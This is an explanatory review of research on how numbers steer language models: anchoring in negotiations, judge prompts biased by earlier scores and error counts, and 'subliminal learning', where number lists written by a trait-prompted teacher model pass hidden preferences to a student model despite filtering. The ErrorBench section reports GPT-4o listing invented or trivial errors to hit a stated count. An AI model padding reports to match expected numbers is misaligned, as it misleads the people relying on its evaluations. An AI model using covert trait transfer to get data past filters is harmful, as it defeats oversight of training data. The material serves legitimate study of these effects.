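The averaging alone could produce this mismatch. Suppose 65 raises the log probability of every answer above 50% by one and lowers that of every answer below 50% by the same amount. The model's estimate rises, but the average contribution is zero because the increases and decreases cancel. Disagreement between the two measures therefore doesn't indicate a hidden mechanism, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about how the model works internally.

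### Suppressing heads in price negotiations

If particular attention heads carry an anchor's influence, suppressing them should reduce that influence. Takenami's group tested this in their simulated price negotiations (武並, Huang and colleagues, *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減*, 2026). The buyer was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 2,560 attention heads. For each head, they compared attention to the seller's opening price with attention to the buyer's own target price. They then selected the ten heads whose attention to the seller's price, relative to the target price, fell most when the prompt warned the buyer about anchoring, and multiplied the output of these heads by 0.01.

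They scored each negotiation as

score = (buyer's limit − final price) / (buyer's limit − target price)

so that 1 means the buyer got the target price and 0 means the buyer paid the most it was supposed to accept. When the seller used anchoring, the average score was −0.55. Suppressing the ten heads raised it to −0.42, while suppressing ten random heads left it at −0.56. For a buyer with a limit of $100 and a target of $80, the improvement would lower the price from $111 to $108.40. Simply warning the buyer worked better, with a score of −0.34, and doing both gave −0.26.

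The improvement from suppression is small and uncertain. Scores varied by about 0.6 across the 130 negotiations. If that figure is a standard deviation, the gain of 0.13 is less than two standard errors, although comparing matching negotiations might be more precise. There was still a gain of 0.06 when the seller was not told to use anchoring, so the heads may affect bargaining more generally. Suppression hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge and conversation.

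The ten heads are spread from layer 1 to layer 52 of 64, which is more consistent with the circuit results for Qwen than with a purely early effect. But the seller's opening price is relevant evidence, so these heads may help the model use relevant numbers and only incidentally respond to irrelevant ones, such as a number from a slot machine. 武並 and colleagues did not test the heads with irrelevant numbers.

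### Larger models and people

None of these experiments shows that models anchor the way people do. Contextual entrainment resembles numeric priming, since both make a number more available regardless of what it referred to. Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy with selective accessibility. But similar behaviour can come from different processes, and Niu and colleagues state that entrainment implies nothing about human cognition.

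It is also unclear how far the circuits generalize to larger models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a sentence from its prompt. In the Qwen3 family, the average increase in log probability per token fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model, which is still about a 28-fold increase in probability per token. The prompt's effect on a different sentence that answered the question grew from 0.06 to 0.27. Larger models seem to copy the prompt's wording slightly less but respond more to its general content. With numbers, they might repeat 49 itself less but be pulled more strongly toward large answers in general, or they might better recognize that the slot machine is irrelevant.

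Researchers outside the companies can't run these tests on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, because patching requires access to a model's internal values. Jhang found that random numbers had almost no effect on those two models' answers. The models may lack the pathway, or their later layers may offset its effect.

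## Expected counts and earlier scores in grading prompts

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, often the output of other models. Its prompt usually contains several numbers, most of them related to the task. The prompt has to state a scale, such as 1 to 5. It may include examples with their scores, or a reference answer with a grade, to show what standard to apply. If the text is a revision, the prompt may contain the earlier version's score. In a proofreading task, it may state how many errors the text contains, which looks like an instruction to find that many.

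A judge should ignore truly incidental numbers, such as a student's ID number or the 97 in an essay's title. How it should treat the other numbers is less clear. An earlier score, for instance, is evidence about the text's quality, but anyone seeking an independent second opinion would want the judge to disregard it. The digits of the scale come closest to being incidental, because five levels of quality can be numbered 1 to 5 or 2 to 6 without changing their meaning.

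### Telling a model how many errors to find

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested what happens when a prompt states the number of errors. The test, called ErrorBench, uses 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked between three and seven grammatical errors in each. Six models listed the errors they found and gave a total, in response to five versions of the prompt:

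- one that asked whether the text had any errors
- one that said it had errors
- one that gave the true number of errors
- one that gave two more than the true number
- one that gave two fewer.

The table shows how far, on average, the reported totals were from the true ones. The last column is the difference between the totals reported after one false number and those reported after the other.

| Model | No number given | Two too few | Two too many | Difference |
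|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 | 3.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 | 3.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +2.0 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 | 0.14 |

The two false numbers are four apart, which gives an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94 for the GPT and Claude models and about 0.05 for the Gemini models. When the false number was two too high, the GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in at least 93% of their responses, while the Gemini models never did. Telling the models only that the text had errors changed each model's average total by less than one.

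The Gemini models listed too few errors with every prompt. The number in the prompt may have had no effect on them, or they may tend to list few errors regardless. Yang's data can't separate these explanations.

### Better counts without better proofreading

Many evaluations would reward a model for following the number. Yang's count score, called Count-F1, compares only the totals:

count score = 2 × (smaller of the reported and true totals) / (reported total + true total)

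If a passage has four errors and a model reports 11, the score is 8/15, or 0.53. If the model reports four, the score is 1, even if none of the four is a real error.

Stating the true total number of errors raised GPT-5.4's average count score from 0.58 to 0.99. Stating a total that was two too high still raised the score to 0.82, because GPT-5.4 listed about seven errors too many when given no total. A program that copied this false total without reading the passage would also score 0.82.

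To find out whether the models had become better at proofreading, Yang repeated the experiment with 83 of the passages and asked for a corrected text as well. A program called ERRANT extracted the individual edits, and Yang compared them with the corrections of two human annotators. The edit score combines precision (P, the share of a model's edits that match the annotators') with recall (R, the share of the annotators' edits that the model made), and gives more weight to precision:

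edit score = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Stating the true total raised the count score by 0.22 on average but the edit score by only 0.04. The two scores measure different things, so equal gains in them aren't equivalent. The contrast is still clear for GPT-5.4, whose count score rose from 0.58 to a perfect 1.00 while its edit score rose from 0.48 to 0.55. In five of the six models, the count score rose significantly more than the edit score.

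Part of the small gain in edit quality may not come from knowing the true total. GPT-5.4 did slightly better (0.56) when the stated total was two too high than when it was correct, so it may have benefited from making a shorter list. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gain (0.15), but it also left out the corrected text in fewer cases (29 instead of 47), and each omission counted as a failure.

This second run also makes the difference between model families less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count score rose from 0.68 to 0.91 when the prompt gave the true total, but it had hardly changed in the main run. Either the model followed the number more closely when it had to correct the text, or it gave a usable total more often.

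Count and edit scores can move in opposite directions. For the main run, Yang estimated edit quality from the models' descriptions of the errors. When the stated total was two below the actual number of errors, GPT-4o's count score fell from 0.81 to 0.74, but its edit score rose from 0.36 to 0.44, probably because it dropped the most doubtful items from its list.

### How GPT-4o got from one error to six

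One passage includes the clause "people think of theirselves lowly and may lead to depression". The annotator marked four errors in the passage: "theirselves", "lowly", a missing "this" before "may lead", and a singular "problem" in an earlier sentence. When the prompt didn't state the number of errors, GPT-4o listed only "theirselves".

When told that there were exactly six errors, GPT-4o listed six, including "theirselves" again. Four of the other five items were about spaces before punctuation marks, and the fifth was about an article before "depression", where the passage has none. GPT-4o still missed the other three errors the annotator had marked. Yang concludes that the model invented errors to reach the total.

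However, the spaces may have been in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed spacing errors in another passage even when the prompt stated no total, and language datasets often store punctuation marks as separate words, with a space on either side. If the models received the text in this form, GPT-4o padded its list with trivial issues it had previously ignored. In either case, its total rose from one to six with no additional matches to the annotator's list.

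A model told that a text contains exactly six errors may list six because it treats the statement as an instruction or simply copies the number, and Yang does not claim that the models were anchored in the psychological sense. An experiment could test these explanations by putting the six in an unrelated sentence, such as one about how many essays the student has written. The explanation matters little for the evaluation, because the prompt contains the answer that earns a good count score.

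Hints like this occur in practice. Yang mentions MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition to correct medical notes that each contained one error or none. The organizers' prompt for GPT-4 included this limit, and one team's prompt also included another model's guess about where the error was. Both hints were relevant to the task, and Yang doesn't suggest that they are widespread.

### Scores from an earlier round

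A model judge often grades a text more than once, such as when a program sends rejected answers back for revision until the judge accepts them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score from one round affects the score in the next. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of decent but not outstanding quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges then scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

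The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99 so that it always implied a rejection. They ran each prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 evaluations in total, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the third prompt with the first, and d is again the standardized effect size.

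| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | d | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
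| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower scores when they saw an earlier score, although the effect was tiny in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The intervals are fairly wide for such a large experiment because they account for the choice of texts, of which there were only 20.

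The earlier scores were random, so the judges would ideally have ignored them, but they could not have detected this because the prompt presented the scores as real. A text that has just failed a review is more likely to be weak than one with no review history, so scoring it somewhat lower is defensible, just as it is reasonable to move toward a figure from a reliable source. The earlier score's influence is still a problem for anyone who treats the new score as independent of it.

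It is harder to determine how much of the effect comes from the number itself. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined how GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing. The model's average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also included an earlier score. The probability that the score began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This suggests the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its value.

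But GPT-4.1 could give scores with decimals, so the first digit would not show a shift from 4.2 to 4.6. When it graded a summary about relativity, the score it gave rose by about 0.27 for every additional point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27.

The experiment has no matched control that replaces the earlier score with a filler. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of the prompt's parts would require a version with an irrelevant number. They also used no earlier scores above the threshold, so we don't know whether a high one would have raised the judges' scores.

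They found a similar effect with labels instead of numbers. A company's classifier had sorted 441 messages into three categories by whether they complied with the company's rules, and had got about half of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it didn't see the classifier's labels, but only 11.3% when the prompt included them. For messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without one.

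### Several scores in one response

Earlier scores can also come from the judge itself, when it rates several qualities of a text in one response. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, then for factual consistency and two other qualities. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' when it rated coherence first and 0.37 when it rated coherence last.

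Stureborg and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, but a judge could also give similar scores because it has formed one overall impression of the text. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, asking for each score separately halved the influence of this impression. The other half remained even though the judge could not see its other scores, so seeing those scores can't fully explain the similarity.

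### The digits on the scale

A scale's digits are arbitrary, so changing them is a good test of whether numbers affect a judge regardless of their meaning. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters rate summaries on a five-point scale that ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. If the digits made no difference, moving the scale up by one would raise every score by one.

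Instead, some models seemed to favour particular digits. On the scale from 2 to 6, two Qwen models mostly gave a 2, the worst score. Fujinuma counted unreadable answers as the lowest score, so some of these may not have been real 2s. But the same models also gave 2 the highest probability on the scale from 0 to 4, where a 2 means average quality.

The choice of digits also affected how well the scores agreed with human ratings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.26 on the 2-to-6 scale and 0.43 on the 3-to-7 scale. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.31 on the 2-to-6 scale and 0.47 on the usual 1-to-5 scale.

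Changing the length of the scale also affects the scores. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly gave scores between 70 and 100 on a scale from 1 to 100, and gave 90 and 95 especially often. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. Agreement between the same judge's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 (where 1 is perfect agreement) for the toxicity of statements, but only 0.74 for the quality of open-ended answers. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the judges sampled their answers at random and their scores might have varied even on a single scale.

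Scores can change even when the digits are replaced with other labels. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, relabelled the levels 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. On one benchmark, GPT-4o changed 18% of its scores with letters and 17% with Roman numerals, and the smaller Qwen3-8B changed about a third. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed even more scores, 24% for GPT-4o and 46% for Qwen3-8B, although the digits stayed the same. The overall distribution of GPT-4o's scores hardly changed, so the increases and decreases must have largely cancelled out. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also finds that the order of the levels matters, in tests of six judges on four datasets.

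### Example scores and reference grades

Graded examples can help a model judge how strictly to grade, but they can also bias it. *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which graded 72 essays on a five-point scale after seeing up to three graded examples. The grade of the last example had the clearest influence. Yoshida's regression results imply that GPT-3.5 graded an essay about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher when the last of three examples had a high grade than when it had a low one. For GPT-4, the difference was at most about 0.06 points.

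These examples were real essays with grades that fitted them, so we can't tell whether the models responded to the grade or to the essay. The same problem affects Li, Dou and colleagues' test of reference answers. When the prompt contained a reference answer with a grade from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give the text they were judging a similar grade. But other models had written each reference answer to match its grade, so the judges may have compared the text with the answer and ignored the grade. To isolate the effect of the grade, an experimenter would have to keep the answer the same and change only its grade.

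Including a score in a grading prompt sometimes improves the judge's grading. A reference answer with a grade of 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark, and the new scores agreed better with human ones. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) added scored examples to help a judge pick the best of four responses, which raised its accuracy from 71.7% by one or two percentage points. An example from a different kind of task helped as much as a related one scored in the same way, so the benefit probably came from showing the judge how the scale is used. The examples did not help when the judge's score was an average of eight attempts.

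The largest effect of examples appeared in a judge that only accepts or rejects answers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 200 answers to questions about videos with different sets of four examples. Human reviewers accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55% or 55.5% when the examples contained two acceptances and two rejections, and 58% when they contained one acceptance and three rejections. It accepted 86% when they contained three acceptances and one rejection. On a second dataset, the same set of examples raised the acceptance rate to 83%, about 20 points above the human rate.

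Ahmad and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples can inflate scores but not lower them. They base this on one set of examples for each direction, and the sets contained different questions and answers. The choice of examples could matter a great deal, because the acceptance rate on the full first dataset ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example was in the prompt. Reusing the same four examples with different verdicts would be a better test, although some of the verdicts would then be wrong.

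### How far a score can move

The graded text stayed the same in all these comparisons. Among the judges that saw an earlier score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average shift, at 0.71 points, or 14% of the scale. Accept-or-reject decisions moved further, by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by about 30 for the judge with mostly positive examples. A score based on counting can change from poor to perfect, as GPT-5.4's did in the second ErrorBench run.

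A small shift in scores can change many decisions if a lot of texts are close to the threshold. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell by 0.25 points, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

These figures come from numbers and examples that gave the judge some information about the text or the standard to apply. They don't estimate the effect of an ID number or the 97 in a title, which give the judge no reason to change its score. Fujinuma's scales show that arbitrary digits can affect small judges, but the judges also had to choose their answers from those digits.

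A number that lowers every text's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. But an earlier score lowered the eight judges' scores by an average of 0.34 points for factual answers and only 0.05 for code review, so it could change which of two systems looks better overall. The risk is greater when only some of the texts come with an earlier score. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a revised answer shown with an earlier score would have to be about 0.4 points better than a first draft shown without one to get the same score.

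## Number sequences in fine-tuning data that pass on a model's traits

Numbers can also influence a model through its fine-tuning data. In a 2025 preprint and a 2026 article in *Nature*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model named owls as its favourite animal far more often after fine-tuning on lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model, instructed to love owls, had generated the lists. In what they called subliminal learning, a trait passes from the teacher model that writes the data to the student model that trains on it, even though the data never mentions the trait.

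In subliminal learning, the number lists pass on the teacher model's traits, whereas anchoring would shift a model's answers toward the size of the numbers. Subliminal learning still shows that numbers with no apparent meaning can change a model's answers.

### From lists of numbers to a favourite animal

The teacher first receives a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." A user prompt then contains a few numbers and a request for up to ten more. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student starts as a copy of the original model and trains on the remaining replies without the system prompt. Afterwards it answers questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

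Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. As a control, a second student trains in the same way on lists of numbers from a copy of the model without the animal prompt. Comparing the two students removes the effect of training on number lists in general. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reused the original code with few changes. They kept 10,000 valid replies from the 30,000 that each teacher wrote, and trained each student with five random seeds.

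Cloud and colleagues found that models could not identify the trait from hundreds or thousands of example lists in a prompt, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). Shuffling the numbers in the replies destroyed the effect.

Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student started from different models, but later evidence is mixed. Andrew Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models through ordinary text, but Gisler and colleagues point out that this text still contained associations with the trait despite filtering. A student could have learned from those associations in the usual way.

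### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that share a starting point. It assumes that

- the teacher and student begin with identical parameters
- the teacher takes one small training step to acquire its trait
- the student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs.

The student can imitate the teacher on any inputs, even ones unrelated to the trait. The theorem guarantees that the student's step will not move it away from the trait, and will move it closer if the teacher's step changed the outputs on those inputs at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the core of the argument.

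Let L be the loss that the teacher reduces to acquire its trait, and g the gradient of L at the shared starting point. The teacher's parameters change by

Δ_T = −a × g

where a is the size of its training step. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then change by about J Δ_T. The student tries to reduce the squared gap between its own outputs and the teacher's, so its parameters change by

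Δ_S = b × Jᵀ J Δ_T

where b is the size of its step and Jᵀ converts the gap in outputs back into changes in parameters. The effect on the teacher's loss is

change in L ≈ g · Δ_S = −(b / a) × ‖J Δ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so L falls or stays the same. This means imitating the teacher on random noise also brings the student closer to the teacher's trait.

Suppose a model has two parameters and one output, which rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second. The teacher changes its parameters by 0.3 and −0.1, so its output rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With b = 1, the student changes its parameters by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Its second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the student still moves in the teacher's direction overall, because the dot product of the two changes, 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01,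 is positive.

This guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from a different model. Its outputs differ from the teacher's mostly because the two models already differed, and its own J turns this difference in outputs into unrelated changes.

The theorem does not cover the owl experiment. The teacher's preference for owls came from a prompt, not a training step, and the student was trained for many steps on a sample of numbers rather than on the teacher's full outputs.

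Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the theorem. A small network, the teacher, learns to recognize handwritten digits using ten outputs, one for each digit. It also has a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same initial parameters as the teacher learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this with three extra outputs and 100 random seeds. The students recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% by chance, although they had never trained on images of digits.

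Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's argument holds beyond the first step. In 78% of steps, imitating the teacher also improved digit recognition slightly. The gradients for imitation and digit recognition were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the small gains added up. When they removed any part of a step that improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. This test exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it left steps that harmed digit recognition unchanged.

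Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, its students first improved and then got worse, which fits the theorem's assumption of small steps. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the transfer to the layers that the digit outputs and extra outputs share. In their analysis, having too few extra outputs keeps much of what the teacher has learned from reaching the student.

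### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

None of this explains which numbers in a list pass on a preference for owls. In 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one can also raise that of an unrelated one. This can happen because a model computes scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter vector. One of their pairs is "owl" and "087". On this account, a teacher model that prefers owls writes "087" more often, and training on "087" makes the student model more likely to say "owl".

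Simon Schrodi and colleagues then showed that transfer still happens without the entangled tokens. They attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. When they left these positions out of the training loss, the transfer disappeared. This narrows down where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how learning to predict the numbers gives the student a favourite animal.

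### Steering vectors

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an answer to that. A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour, for example to make it talk about cats. Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. They calculate both as averages over number prompts x:

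teacher vector = mean of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

student vector = mean of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h is an internal vector of the original model and h_student is the corresponding vector in the fine-tuned student. The directions of the teacher and student vectors became more similar during training, but for students trained on neutral lists, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

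Blank and colleagues intervened on these vectors and found that they help cause the effect. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its lists, almost no preference passed to the student. When they used the vector in place of the system prompt, the lists still passed on the preference. Adding the student vector to the original model also made it name the animal more often. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed over half of the effect, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the student's behaviour.

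This account can also explain why students learn a preference for some animals and not others. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The better an animal's teacher vector produced the preference when they added it directly to the original model, the more students tended to learn that preference from numbers (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the number lists had an effect.

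The failure of traits to pass between different models has a similar explanation. A vector that makes a model talk about cats also changes the numbers it writes, and those changes differ between models. Adding a model's own vector made the numbers from its own teacher easier to predict, but adding the corresponding vectors to another model, OLMo, made the numbers from Qwen's teachers harder for OLMo to predict.

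Hadley and Gultepe reached a partly different conclusion two months later, using Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When they gave the teacher its bias with a steering vector, the student's internal changes closely resembled that vector. When they used a system prompt instead, they found no such resemblance, even though the student's preference changed at least as much.

The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about cat", while Blank and colleagues measured the system prompt's effect when the model was about to write numbers. A student could imitate that effect without matching a general vector for cats. But Hadley and Gultepe also kept the student's weights fixed and trained only a steering vector on the lists, which worked for lists from steered teachers but not for lists from prompted ones. This is harder to reconcile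 with Blank and colleagues' account, although the two groups used different models and Hadley and Gultepe's vector acted at only one layer.

Hadley and Gultepe believe that the link between animals and numbers comes from arbitrary connections in the model's weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Noise should weaken any link that depends on meaning. However, it might also make a model's preferences easier to change in general, which could be tested by training the noisy copies on text that openly praises owls.

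### Low-rank training and the system prompt

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its strength. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

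Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, and there was no effect for dolphins at any rank. The effect disappeared when all the weights could change.

Transfer also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained each student under a prompt that identified the model as Qwen or as ChatGPT, or under an empty prompt. They then tested each student under all three. The table shows how often students with rank-32 adapters named wolves after learning from a wolf-loving teacher.

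| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

When the training and test prompts differed, the rates depended almost entirely on the test prompt: about 1% to 2% with the Qwen prompt, 13% with an empty prompt and 19% to 20% with the ChatGPT prompt. These are probably close to the rates without any transfer. If so, almost nothing transferred when the prompts differed, and the 19.9% in the first row is not evidence that some of the preference carried over.

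Nief and colleagues traced the effect to single words. When they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, they reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere else reproduced very little.

These results fit the steering-vector account better than the titles suggest. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the adapter's weights reproduced most of the effect, as we would expect if the student had learned roughly one vector. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when all the weights could change. The student may learn a steering vector that is active mainly when the familiar prompt is present.

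It is still too strong to call the whole phenomenon an artifact of low-rank training. The theorem doesn't assume such training, and the digit networks learned without it. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, but Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students, which used the same model, chose the target animal almost every time. Both studies used LoRA, so some other detail of the training must matter.

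The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, is one such detail. Blank and colleagues found transfer with Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, but not with plain gradient descent, where a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the training. Another group reports transfer with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

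### The September 2026 reproduction

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original animal result in Qwen2.5-7B, then tried other traits, tasks and models. Politicians produced the largest effects. A Qwen student whose teacher loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But some animals went the other way. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named these animals less often than the control did.

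The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that whatever makes Ministral different might help prevent subliminal learning. But they trained all their students at rank 8, and Nief and colleagues had found that a preference for eagles needed rank 64 to transfer strongly in Qwen. The effect would have to stay weak in Ministral at other ranks before we could call the model immune.

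Training also lowered Qwen's share of valid replies to the animal questions, from about 99% to 50% in students of animal-loving teachers. Some of the invalid replies expressed the trait without giving a one-word answer, so counting only how often a student names the animal misses some of what it learned.

Transfer generally became stronger as the numbers went from three digits to two and then one, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less information about the teacher. They suggest that a smaller set of tokens concentrates the signal, but they did not test this. Chess moves also passed on preferences, but less strongly than numbers did.

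The lists look harmless. Both the teacher's lists and the control lists contain too many numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. Given one list of each kind, a simple classifier trained to tell them apart would rank them correctly 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that no specific number is responsible for the preference.

The lists could still carry a useful signal even with a score this close to chance. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, 0.53 corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the two kinds of list, which is far too small to tell which kind a single list is. But the average over 10,000 lists is uncertain by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, so a real difference of this size would be obvious in the whole dataset, which is what the student trains on.

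### When the student learns a related trait

A student may also learn something close to the teacher's trait. In October 2026, Zhao and Zhong, in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), trained students on numbers from teachers with 30 different favourite colours and measured how each student's probability of naming every colour changed. They did the same for animals and cities. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, the measure is

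gain(z, z′) = mean of ln [P(z′) after training / P(z′) before training]

averaged over ten questions. A gain of 1 means that the answer became about 2.7 times as likely.

One teacher's favourite colour was vermilion. Its student's final gain over a control student was only 0.16 for vermilion (a factor of about 1.2), but 6.21 for scarlet (about 500) and 10.89 for red (about 54,000). Testing this student only for vermilion would have shown almost no effect.

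Across 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. If all 30 traits had an equal chance of coming first, this would happen 97% of the time, so the teacher's own trait came first about seven times as often as chance would predict.

The 75.3% also includes changes unrelated to the teacher's trait. Early in training, the probability of blue, the original model's usual answer, fell with 29 of the 30 colour teachers, while most other colours became more likely. Zhao and Zhong removed such general changes before testing whether related traits increase together. In all 30 conditions, gains were still larger within groups of similar traits than between them. The conditions included five models and several kinds of data besides numbers, such as chemical symbols and Python code.

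The comparison also provides evidence about the proposed mechanisms. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of adding a teacher's vector to the original model correlated with the pattern of gains (0.35 to 0.81). Correlations were much lower for measures based on entangled tokens (−0.13 to 0.44). The similarity between two traits' effects on the teacher's number probabilities also correlated with the gains (0.28 to 0.72).

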